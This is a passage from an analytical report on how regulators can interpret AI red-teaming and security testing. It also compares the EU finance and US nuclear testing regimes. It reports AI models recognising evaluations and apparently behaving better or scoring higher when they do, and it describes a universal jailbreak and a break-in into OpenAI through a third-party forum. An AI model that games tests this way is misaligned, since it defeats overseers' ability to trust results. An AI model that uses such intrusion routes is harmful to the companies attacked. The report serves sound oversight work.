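The last step is to write the claim. The invented developer could defend a sentence describing what happened: six testers with stated skills attacked a named version through the public interface for 240 hours, in English, and got nothing that two biologists judged usable. If the developer wrote "Our safeguards are effective", it would also be predicting the results of attacks that nobody tried and judging the remaining risk acceptable. Spelda and Stritecky argue that any such prediction from a limited sample of tests rests on assumptions about how errors are distributed across the whole system, which the tests cannot establish. The prediction can still be a good one, and its reliability can be roughly estimated from the amount of evidence.

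### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models like the invented developer's have a serious weakness of the kind the testers are looking for. Before the exercise, the chance that any one of these models has the weakness is 30 per cent. Suppose also that the detection rate, the probability that an exercise finds a serious weakness that is present, is 60 per cent. The testers then find the weakness in 180 of the 300 models and miss it in 120. If they never raise a false alarm, the 700 models without the weakness also get clean results. That makes 820 clean results, 120 of them for models with the weakness, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has it from 30 per cent to about 15 per cent (120/820).

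With *p* for the chance of a weakness before the exercise and *d* for the detection rate, the general formula is:

chance of a weakness after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table repeats the calculation for three detection rates. Its last column gives the result when the testers report a weakness, assuming they wrongly report one in 1 per cent of sound models.

| Detection rate | Weak models missed, out of 300 | Chance of a weakness after a clean result | Chance of a weakness after a finding |
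|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 28% | 81% |
| 60% | 120 | 15% | 96% |
| 90% | 30 | 4% | 97% |

A clean red-team result is reassuring if the testers are excellent but gives the reader little new information if they are poor. The developer could report the result to the AI Office in the same words in either case. The share of weaknesses that testers find in a real exercise is seldom obvious, but organisers can estimate it by planting known weaknesses and counting how many are found.

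The starting figure matters too, and 30 per cent may be too low. All six of the exercises in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review found problematic or risky behaviour. The review doesn't supply a starting figure for the pathogen case, because somebody had chosen to publicise those exercises and much problematic behaviour is not a serious weakness. But an official who thought the chance of a weakness was 90 per cent would still put it at 78 per cent after a clean result from testers with a 60 per cent detection rate. The official might then reasonably suspect that the testers had missed a weakness, rather than conclude that the model had none.

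A second exercise helps if it can catch what the first one missed. If another team, also with a 60 per cent detection rate, finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. This assumes that the two teams' failures are independent. Teams with the same instructions, training and tools tend to overlook the same things, and if they overlook exactly the same things, the second clean result adds nothing.

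A finding is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If testers detect 60 per cent of serious weaknesses and raise false alarms on 1 per cent of sound models, a finding is 60 times as likely from a weak model as from a sound one. A clean result is only about two and a half times as likely from a sound model as from a weak one. For a clean result to be equally strong evidence that a model is sound, the testers would need to detect more than 98 per cent of serious weaknesses.

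A red-team finding can be checked, unlike a failure to find something. A second person can repeat the attack on the same version of the model, and a biologist can examine the reply. Once the finding is confirmed, the testers' skill hardly matters. If an amateur gets working instructions in an hour, the safeguards have failed, even if the developer designed the exercise badly. A confirmed finding therefore proves that this version had at least one serious weakness, but it doesn't show whether the next version has it too.

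### Random trials and attackers who choose

Automated testing makes it cheap to send a model hundreds of requests and count the failures. If there are none, a shortcut known as the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the model fails on a proportion *q* of all requests, and each trial is an independent random draw from those requests. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a run of *n* clean trials would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

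(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *nq* is about 3 and *q* is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

This result is useful for assessing ordinary use. If the invented developer drew 300 health questions at random from those its customers ask, and qualified graders found no dangerous answers, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 such questions would get a dangerous answer. That may still be far too many, because a service that answers a million health questions a day could be giving 10,000 dangerous answers. The developer would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The 1 per cent bound also assumes perfect grading, and it doubles to 2 per cent if the graders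 notice only half of all failures.

An attacker chooses requests rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the safeguards. In 300 random trials, the developer would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, and could truthfully report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. An attacker who found that wording could share it and reuse it with close to 100 per cent success, even though the failure rate among random requests would still be one in a million.

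Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the safeguards against malicious hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited content in response to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. A test that sent the same queries without the jailbreak might have given a very low failure rate. Testing that adapts to the system can expose failures in defences that seemed sound under a fixed set of tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites work in which adaptive testing brought out substantially more unsafe behaviour.

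Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Reported success rates often hide the effect of repetition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that some rates count a single attempt at each request while others take the best of several, so two figures with the same name may measure different things.

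Percentages based on a developer's own test set call for similar care. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a large improvement on those requests. A determined attacker's chance of success could be higher or lower than 8.5 per cent, because the attacker may use methods outside the set and try many times, but will also face the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds to the model's own refusals.

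#### Reporting effort instead

For deliberate misuse, "six specialists failed in 240 hours" is a better report than "the model passed 300 trials" because it describes a search by people who were trying to succeed. A reader can compare their effort with what an attacker might put in. An organised group could easily manage 240 hours of specialist work, but a bored teenager is unlikely to.

The arithmetic behind the rule of three gives a rough way to interpret the number. Suppose the testers have the same small chance of success in every hour, so that the average time to a success is *m* hours. The chance of no success in *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/*m*), which falls to 5 per cent when *T*/*m* is about 3. After 240 hours without success, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that comparable testers would need at least 80 hours on average. The assumption of a constant chance is crude,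 because testers' chances rise as they learn and fall as they run out of ideas. The estimate is still a useful check on exaggeration, since 240 hours without success are reasonable evidence against a weakness that takes a week to find, but not against one that takes six months.

The hours testers spend are also easier to interpret when they succeed, because the figure then estimates the effort needed for a first successful attack. A universal jailbreak that took specialists three months gives the developer more time to notice and respond than one that took an afternoon. But the protection may be brief, because the next attacker can copy a published method in minutes.

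### What developers disclose

Published accounts of red-teaming rarely contain enough detail for these calculations. Ofcom interviewed experts, spoke to companies and took part in exercises, and found no agreed industry standard for red-teaming. It also found that results are hard to compare, even between two exercises in the same organisation. Some developers worry that a standard would lock in one approach while the field is still young. That is a fair reason not to require particular methods, but a much weaker reason for developers not to describe the methods they used.

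The effort figures that Ofcom collected illustrate the difficulty:

- OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4, each for 10 to 40 hours, over six months.
- Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2.
- Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers, who produced nearly 40,000 prompts in eight months.
- Google's exercises typically last between one and a half and three months.

Only OpenAI's figures allow an estimate of total hours, between 500 and 2,000. A reader cannot tell whether Meta's 350 people worked more hours than OpenAI's 50, let alone which group was more likely to find a serious weakness. All these figures are several years old and concern models much less capable than today's.

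Even a total in hours or days can mislead unless it separates time spent attacking the model from time spent on other work. Ofcom estimated the staff time for a fictional exercise in which a social media service tests a chatbot for content about eating disorders. A team of 12 would need 143 person-days, but only 55 of those would go on running the attacks, and the rest would go on planning, analysis and writing. A company could honestly report either number as the size of its exercise.

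Disclosure is just as uneven. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that only three of the six exercises they reviewed had resulted in published examples of specific harmful behaviour. One developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Others withheld details because attackers might use them. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a working jailbreak, but it hardly explains why companies didn't disclose the cost of their expert teams. It was often difficult to tell whether a developer had dealt with the risks its testers found. To address the clean-result problem, the review recommends that reports name the significant areas of risk that the testers knowingly left alone. Two years later, Feffer and colleagues were still finding publications that mentioned red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions.

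OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, citing offline tests, a "rigorous" programme of internal and external testing, and new rounds of automated red-teaming. It also runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that they no longer work. These are good evidence that the developer has closed routes it already knew about. For unknown routes, a reader has to estimate what share the testing would have found, and the word "rigorous" is little help without details of the testers' hours, access and standard of success.

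Repeating an exercise may not reproduce its result either. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is specific to one session and suggest averaging over several runs. Averaging accounts for chance variation between sessions, but not for a fault that all the runs share, such as a judge that can't detect a dangerous reply.

### When the model recognises the test

Current models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In that case, a clean result is evidence of how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

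The problem is most serious for exercises that test what a model does without being asked, for instance whether it deceives its operators during a long task. It is probably less serious for the pathogen exercise, because the testers send much the same requests as real attackers would. The model therefore has fewer clues that it is being tested, and a model that refuses everyone who looks like a tester will also refuse many real attackers.

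Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The rates VentureBeat reported for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, were much lower: less than 10 per cent in Anthropic's own measurement and 12.7 per cent in AISI's measurement of a preview version. These figures don't establish a trend, because the rate depends on the test as well as the model, and an artificial scenario is easier to recognise as a test than a realistic one.

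A model can remark that a scenario looks like a test and then act as it would have anyway, so a rate of 41.1 per cent does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in 41.1 per cent of cases. There is some evidence, however, that recognition does affect results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, observed that GPT-5 could sometimes identify the exact evaluation it was in and, according to VentureBeat, that it seemed mostly to use this to get a better score. Researchers who count only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion also miss those in which it recognises a test without writing so. Forkast reports that two researchers have expressed deep concern about a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, which would make such cases harder to catch.

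Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company. AISI built it on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and found that its version substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. AISI also ran the simulation with tasks based on its staff's real use of a coding assistant, which helps separate suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion with other causes. Anthropic now includes evaluation awareness in the published test reports for its models, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

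In the Bayes calculation, evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate. If it cut the rate from 60 to 35 per cent, a clean result would leave a 22 per cent chance of a serious weakness instead of 15 per cent. Training a model against the developer's own tests can have a similar effect. In both cases the result becomes less informative even though the testers' recorded hours, skill and access stay the same, so a careful reader needs a measurement of evaluation awareness alongside the result.

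### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that treating AI red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They also argued that public discussion of red-teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution, but they accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private.

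All six exercises in the review found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. The review suggests that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams that might recommend it often lack the power to enforce it. Spelda and Stritecky argue that current testing tools are too limited to justify companies' safety claims, and that the public accepts those claims because of the routines of testing and announcement around them.

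A record of no cancelled releases doesn't show whether a developer ignored its testers or properly used their findings to repair weaknesses before release. Developers have also limited releases because of test results. For example, Ofcom cites OpenAI's decision to limit the release of Voice Engine, a system that generates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

The same 2024 review also contains the best reply to the charge that red-teaming is an empty ritual. In all six of its cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This supports using red-teaming to find weaknesses, but it doesn't support citing a clean result as evidence of compliance.

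Much of the disagreement about clean results depends on whether anyone can estimate the detection rate. Spelda and Stritecky are right that no feasible amount of testing can guarantee a model's safety, but an official deciding whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk can still use weaker evidence. A fall from 30 to 15 per cent in the chance of a serious weakness is useful, but to infer it, a reader needs grounds for thinking that the testers would have found 60 per cent of serious weaknesses. Someone who has seen only "we red-teamed the model" must allow for a detection rate of 10 per cent or less and should hardly change their mind, so the critics seem to be right about such reports.

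Feffer and colleagues' 2024 paper lists questions whose answers would supply much of the missing information. They cover which version the testers attacked, what safeguards were already in place, who the testers were and what might have biased them, whether their resources realistically matched an attacker's, and whether they had a time limit. They also cover the criteria for success and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise. Two experts could use the answers to argue about whether the detection rate was nearer 10 or 60 per cent, though not to calculate it exactly.

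The hypothetical developer could answer most of these questions from its existing records. The AI Office would then know that the six testers worked only in English, posed as novices, and stopped after 40 hours each. It could ask for a second team with different skills to start from the first team's logs and try the languages and methods that the first team left out.

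## Simulated attacks on a developer's own security

An official reading a security red-team report needs to know who the testers were and what conditions they worked under, just as with a report on a model. Suppose the invented developer retrains its help desk and pays for a second simulated theft of its weights. This time the testers fail, and the company tells the AI Office that its weights are "protected against well-funded criminals". Whether the failure supports that claim depends on which attacker the testers imitated, what access they started with, which methods the company permitted, how long they had, and whether the company's defenders knew about the test.

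### What the test has to specify

Gekker and colleagues classify attackers by operational capacity (OC), a scale that researchers at the RAND Corporation set out in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each class combines a kind of attacker with a rough limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation. This is more precise than a label like "well-funded criminals", which could mean a gang with ten thousand dollars or one with ten million.

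| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state cyber organisation on a routine operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
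| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The outside group in the Code of Practice's Security Goal matches the definition of an OC3 attacker almost exactly, so an official could reasonably read the phrase as a claim that the developer is protected against OC3 attackers.

A failed attack supports that claim to the extent that the testers were at least as well placed as a real OC3 group. Testers most often fall short on time. Ten testers working for two weeks put in 20 person-weeks, compared with about 170 for ten criminals working for four months.

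Companies can make up for some of the missing time by giving testers an ordinary employee's account, so that they skip breaking into the network and spend all their time trying to reach the weights from inside it. Even if the testers fail, the company learns something about its inner defences, which a team that never got past the perimeter would not have tested. If they succeed, the company knows that those defences are weak, but not how easily an outsider could get far enough to exploit the weakness. An outsider's overall chance depends on both stages. If an OC3 group had a 10 per cent chance of getting into the network and a 20 per cent chance of reaching the weights from there, its overall chance would be 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2).

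The kind of account the testers start from also matters. A real intruder might get in through an administrator's laptop and have a much easier second stage than testers who started from a junior employee's account. A report that mentions only "internal access" doesn't show which kind of account the testers had.

Gekker and colleagues want the specification of permitted methods to cover running malicious code, deploying malware, deceiving staff, using real or simulated human informants and testing physical security. They report that companies frequently restrict what testers may do and give them too few resources. A company may have good reasons for a restriction, such as not wanting strangers to run malware on the machines that train its next model or testers to bribe real employees. But any claim based on the test should then state the restriction. If the invented developer kept its testers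 out of its buildings, the test provides no evidence about its security against a thief who enters in person.

Testers need the skills to try attacks that are specific to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues mention attacks on the systems that train models, the systems that run them for customers, and the access controls on training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They also want testers to check whether an intruder could speed up an attack by taking over the company's own AI tools.

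The last item is whether the defenders know about the test. If the invented developer had warned its help desk that testers would be calling during the first half of March, the staff would have refused every password reset for two weeks, and the test would have shown how the company behaves when it expects an attack. If the defenders don't know, the test also shows whether they notice an intruder, how long that takes and what they do next. A few people must know, so that somebody can stop the test before it causes damage or the company calls the police.

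With these details the developer could defend a narrower statement. It might say that ten testers with no inside access attacked its network for sixteen weeks from March 2026 without reaching the weights. It could add that the testers were allowed to use malware and deceive staff but not enter buildings, and that its security team, which had not been told about the test, first noticed them in week five. An official could compare this with the description of OC3 and see that the test covered most of it but left out bribery and burglary, which a criminal syndicate could use.

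### Why the strongest states are out of reach

A company can hire testers to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. An intelligence service on a top-priority operation can intercept communications, place people inside the company, use software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and wait for years. A private firm has neither the resources nor the legal authority for most of this.

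Testers may have fewer skills and much less time than a state's spies, so Gekker and colleagues propose that companies compensate by giving the testers better access than the spies might get. This would include an insider's credentials, entry to the buildings, full knowledge of how the systems work, and a foothold in the network of the kind that a secret software flaw would provide. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes a failed attack hard to interpret because neither the testers nor the spies are clearly better placed. If the testers reach the weights, the company knows that its defences would fail against a state with similar access. If they fail, a state might still succeed by a method that none of the testers knew.

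Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments run or assist with these simulated attacks, because officials can draw on intelligence about what hostile states do. The two sides would need rules for agreeing the scope, handling sensitive findings and making sure that flaws are repaired. The developer would also need some trust in the government agency, since the tests would show it how to break in. An agency that found an unknown flaw in widely used software might be tempted to keep it secret for use in its own operations.

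No agreed standard exists for tests at this level, so a company that advertises an "OC5 red team" is using a label that nobody can check. Gekker and colleagues want specifications that state the person-years of expert work and the operating budget, because vague guidance lets a company spend too little, restrict the testers and still claim to have complied. They accept that very rigid requirements might lead some companies to reject the specifications altogether.

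Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells this kind of testing, and the paper discloses that the specifications could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop used to set the paper's priorities, in which these specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method and recommendations. The ranking still rests on the scores of a small group (14 people attended the workshop), and readers should probably discount it somewhat. The judgement about OC5 is easier to accept, since a firm that sells red-teaming has no obvious reason to understate what red-teaming can do.

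### The Hacktron break-in

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that an outsider can learn something, but only a limited amount, from one successful attack. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and through them reached the company's internal code. The three wrote under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. To prove they had access, they used an employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to propose a harmless change to the code, and then stopped. They say they reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI later paid them $6,500 through its bug-bounty programme.

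The researchers used Claude models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that they spent under $3,000 on AI use over a two-month project, in which they also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. The OpenAI part took a few days of an AI agent's time and a few hours of human time, and presumably cost less than the total. These costs don't include the researchers' expertise, which a less experienced attacker would have to find elsewhere.

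#### Was it inside the rules?

The bug-bounty programme covered only part of the break-in, although news reports described all of it as part of the programme. The researchers first entered OpenAI's public help forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse. In a comment reproduced by rootxharsh and colleagues, OpenAI said when it paid the reward that its programme "explicitly excluded" testing against the forum. The reward was for what the researchers had found on OpenAI's side, not for what they did to Discourse.

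OpenAI had a plausible reason for the exclusion, since a company can't simply give strangers permission to attack somebody else's servers. But the attack began on the excluded system, so a researcher who kept to the programme's rules would not have started there and might never have found this route. Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*) that an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in OpenAI's own code, because every company depends on other companies' software. For anyone reading a security test, the list of excluded systems is therefore as important as the list of findings.

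#### What it shows about OpenAI's security

The break-in proves that on 25 July 2026 three skilled people could get from a public forum to OpenAI's internal code despite OpenAI's defences. Their effort was closer to OC2 than to OC3. If OpenAI had claimed that day that its internal code was protected against criminal syndicates, it would have been wrong.

According to a Wall Street Journal report that NDTV Profit summarises, the researchers had a special version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners, and a criminal might not have been able to get it. But a real OC3 group would have had more people and several months, so the claim probably still fails.

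We learn very little from this case about the security of the model weights, because the researchers don't report having reached them or tried to. Weights can sit behind barriers that don't protect ordinary code, and nobody tested those barriers here. CBS News reasons that if a small company can get into OpenAI in a few days, an enemy state could probably do it too, possibly faster. This seems right about getting in, but it doesn't establish whether a state could then copy the weights, which is the second stage in the calculation above.

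Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have noticed the attack without being told. The researchers submitted their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, several hours before they used the employees' accounts, and afterwards also contacted people they knew at the company. OpenAI had therefore been warned before the most serious part of the attack.

The evidence about repair is better. OpenAI confirmed a fix on a Saturday, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Its spokesperson told CNA (*Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*) that the company had narrowed the permissions granted by signing in to the forum and cancelled the affected sessions. This is a good sign that OpenAI can act quickly on a clear report from a friendly expert, though an intruder would not have sent one.

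The break-in also doesn't show how OpenAI's security compares with other developers'. Hacktron had been looking at several advanced AI companies, and the public doesn't know how hard it tried at each. Bug bounties generally have this problem, because the company pays for successes and nobody records the hours spent on searches that found nothing. A year with few findings may therefore mean strong defences or a lack of interest. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised its top reward to that amount for exceptional critical findings. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) says the company also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers. The higher reward will probably attract more searching, but officials still won't know from it how much searching took place.

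#### The effect of better attack tools

The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found the flaw they needed but could not turn it into a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night. The newer model produced a working attack in about three hours, according to CNA.

If the researchers had stopped a day earlier, they could honestly have reported a flaw they could not exploit, and OpenAI might have given it low priority. Gekker and colleagues ask for specifications to cover how a company should treat weaknesses that testers find but fail to exploit. The Hacktron case is a good reason to take such weaknesses seriously, since testers may fail because of their tools rather than the company's defences.

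It also makes the OC classes harder to apply. The classes are based on an attacker's people, time and money, and AI changes what a given amount of each can achieve. Pedhapati told CBS News that the attack would have taken him two to three months alone and without Claude, and that with the models released since, it might take him less than a day. These are his own estimates, and his company sells security services, but even a much smaller effect would let an OC2 attacker do some of what used to require OC3 resources. A test report should therefore name the AI models that the testers used. If those models later improve greatly, an earlier clean result deserves less weight, even if the company has changed nothing.

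### Threat-led testing in European finance

EU financial supervisors have a legal procedure that specifies most of the details missing from the Hacktron case. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, authorities select banks, insurers and other financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, a form of security red-teaming, normally at least once every three years. The detailed method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to fit DORA.

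The test begins with a small control team inside the firm. Almost no other employees know about the test. The team identifies the firm's essential functions, such as making payments, and the systems that support them. The firm then proposes a scope that covers several or all of these functions, which the authority must validate. If a bank tried to leave out its weakest payment system, the authority could object before the test started.

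An outside provider of threat intelligence then studies who would want to attack this particular firm and how they usually work. The control team chooses at least three scenarios from this research, with the authority's approval. One might imitate a criminal group that steals through fraudulent transfers, and another a state that wants to disrupt payments. The scenarios have to follow from the intelligence, so the firm can't invent a convenient attacker.

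The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers work on the live systems that handle customers' money, and the firm's defenders don't know that a test is under way. This is riskier than attacking a copy, so the control team watches throughout and can suspend the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a foothold in the network, so that they don't spend the remaining weeks on one obstacle. The testers record this help so that readers of their report can see which stages they completed on their own.

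Under DORA, a test can also include an outside technology provider if a firm's important functions depend on it, and the firm must take steps to ensure that the provider takes part. If a test might harm the provider's other customers, several financial firms can arrange a joint test of the provider. A similar rule would have given OpenAI a lawful way to test its forum.

Once the attack is over, the firm tells its defenders. The testers write up what they did, the defenders write up what they saw, and the two sides then go through the attack together, which is called purple-teaming. A bank may learn, for example, that its monitoring software raised an alarm in the third week and that an analyst dismissed it as false. Gekker and colleagues recommend purple-teaming for AI companies too, arguing that defenders learn more from working with the attackers than from reading their report.

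The firm finally sends the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and the documents that show how it ran the test. In return it receives an attestation that the test met the legal requirements. A firm can receive one even if its defences failed. For example, if testers moved money out of a bank customer's account and nobody noticed, the bank would still receive its attestation as long as it had run the test properly and completed the paperwork. The attestation lets supervisors in other EU countries accept the test without asking for another one.

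The supervisor still learns about the stolen money, because it also receives the summary of findings. DORA separately requires financial firms to manage their technology risks properly, and the supervisor can use the findings to judge whether they do. The arrangement thus resembles Article 55 of the AI Act, but DORA is much more specific about what counts as a test.

### Mock attacks at American nuclear plants

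The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at US nuclear power plants through force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach the plant's vital equipment and the guards try to stop it. Federal law requires these exercises at each plant at least once every three years.

The exercise is based on the NRC's own definition of the attacker, called the design basis threat. It describes the kind of assault a plant must be able to defeat, including the attackers' weapons and possible help from an insider. The public version omits details such as the exact number of attackers. Because each plant is legally required to protect itself against this threat, the operator can't choose a weaker opponent, and a poor performance bears directly on whether the plant has met that requirement.

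Before the mock attack, inspectors study the plant's defensive plan and use tabletop exercises to look for weak points. They focus on target sets, the NRC's term for combinations of equipment whose loss could release radioactive material. Destroying one pump may not cause a release if another can take over, so the attackers usually need to reach several pieces of equipment.

The NRC plans and judges the exercise, and the attackers are a specially trained team drawn largely from the nuclear industry's own security staff. The plant knows the dates in advance, since an unannounced assault on armed guards could get someone killed. The guards taking part know roughly when an attack will come but not where or how, and a separate shift protects the plant during the exercise. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits without bullets, and controllers decide when the attackers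 have "destroyed" a piece of equipment.

If the attackers destroy a full target set, the inspectors look for the cause. A fault in the defensive plan or in the guards' performance can become a formal finding, which the NRC grades from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red. A more serious grade brings more inspection. If the exercise exposes a serious gap, the plant has to correct it or put temporary protection in place without waiting for the grade. The NRC withholds the details from the public because they would help a real attacker.

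The NRC can also declare an exercise indeterminate if an accident or artificial feature distorted it too much to show whether the defence worked. Few AI red-team reports allow for this outcome, though it would suit many of them. If the invented developer had ended its sixteen-week test after ten days because of a product launch, "indeterminate" would describe the result better than "no serious findings".

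A plant that does well in the exercise has shown that its guards could stop one attack of a defined strength when they were expecting one. The exercise can't rule out that guards may be less alert on an ordinary night, or that real attackers may be stronger than the design basis threat. But it lets the regulator watch the defence at work, which an auditor who reads the plant's security plan doesn't get to do.

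### What each regime lets a regulator conclude

| | EU finance | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Chosen for each firm from outside threat intelligence | Defined by the regulator for all plants |
| Who attacks | Testers that meet legal standards, usually from outside | A trained industry team, supervised by the regulator |
| What the defenders know | Nothing, apart from a small control team | The dates, but not the plan of attack |
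| Target | Live systems | The real plant, with simulated weapons and damage |
| Formal result | Attestation that the test met the rules | Findings graded for significance |
| What the regulator can conclude | The firm has had a demanding test and has a plan to repair what it found | The defence did or did not stop a defined attacker in that exercise |

The formal results differ because the duties differ. DORA requires financial firms to hold the test, so the authority certifies the process. A nuclear plant must be able to defeat a particular threat, and the mock attack tests one instance of this. A regulator who wants to know whether a company is adequately protected would learn more from the nuclear approach, if the exercise is realistic enough. The financial approach tests detection better, because the defenders don't expect the attack.

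### What an AI rule could copy

The easiest feature to borrow is the regulator's approval of a test's scope before it begins. If the invented developer had proposed to forbid telephone calls in its simulated theft, the AI Office could have refused to accept the exercise, with almost no effort. At present it would learn about the restriction afterwards, if at all. The rules on outside providers would be nearly as useful, since AI companies rely on many such providers and the Hacktron researchers got in through one.

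An AI rule could also adopt the minimum length, the leg-ups and the practice of not telling defenders about the test. Twelve weeks would be close to the "several months" in the definition of OC3. Live testing needs more care because testers could corrupt a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, just as a bank's testers could interrupt payments. A harmless marker file, like the one in the invented theft, reduces the risk because testers can prove they reached the weights' location without copying or changing anything valuable.

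The most valuable feature of the nuclear regime is its fixed definition of the attacker. The Code of Practice already comes close to this, because its Security Goal sets a minimum that every signatory must meet. If a rule required protection against OC3 and the regulator approved a test as a fair imitation of OC3, testers who reached the weights would provide strong evidence that the company had broken the rule. The company could no longer reply that the attacker was unrealistic. Under the American framework laws, by contrast, a company can choose its own attacker and then pass a test against it.

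Grading the findings would be harder to transfer to AI developers. The NRC can define a target set because engineers understand well which combinations of equipment keep a reactor safe, and because there are a limited number of ways to cross a fence. A company network has many more routes, and they change whenever someone installs software or connects a new service. If testers at the invented developer reached the weights, the grade would be obvious. If they got halfway, experts might disagree about how serious it was, and the Hacktron researchers' overnight change of fortune suggests that some would be wrong. Grades also give a company a reason to cheat, as guards at a US nuclear weapons site did when they saw the plans for a mock attack beforehand.

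There is a reasonable case for using both kinds of result. The regulator would first attest that the test was good enough for its findings to be worth reading, then judge the findings separately. A company whose testers had too few resources would fail the first step, whatever they reported. A company that ran an excellent test and did badly would get credit for the test but still have to answer for its defences. This would be expensive, but only a small number of companies develop the most advanced models, whereas DORA's authorities oversee the whole of European finance.

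Staffing would be the greater difficulty. Central banks have teams that know how to supervise these tests, and the NRC has decades of experience with mock attacks. The AI Office would need to hire people for this work. It would also need new powers, because the EU's rules for evaluating models don't cover attacks on a developer's staff or offices. For OC5, it would also need intelligence that national governments hold and don't readily share.

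An AI rule should probably not copy the three-year interval. A nuclear plant's fences and pumps change slowly, so a result from two years ago may still describe the plant fairly well. In that time, an AI developer may have moved its weights to different data centres, and attackers will have better tools. A rule could instead require a new test when the developer makes a major change to where it keeps its weights, or when the AI models available to attackers improve markedly. Gekker and colleagues think that continuous or near-continuous attacks may be worth more than periodic ones. They point to the NRC's resident inspectors as a model. At least two of these inspectors work full-time at every operating reactor site.

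## Rehearsing the response to an incident

In the hypothetical developer's sixteen-week test, the security team first noticed the attackers in week five. If the attackers had been real thieves, the company would then have had to work out what they had accessed, shut them out, tell the authorities and make its systems safe again. Tabletop exercises and operational drills test different parts of that response, so a regulator who hears that a developer "exercised its incident response" needs to know which parts it tested.

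### Six steps and how to measure them

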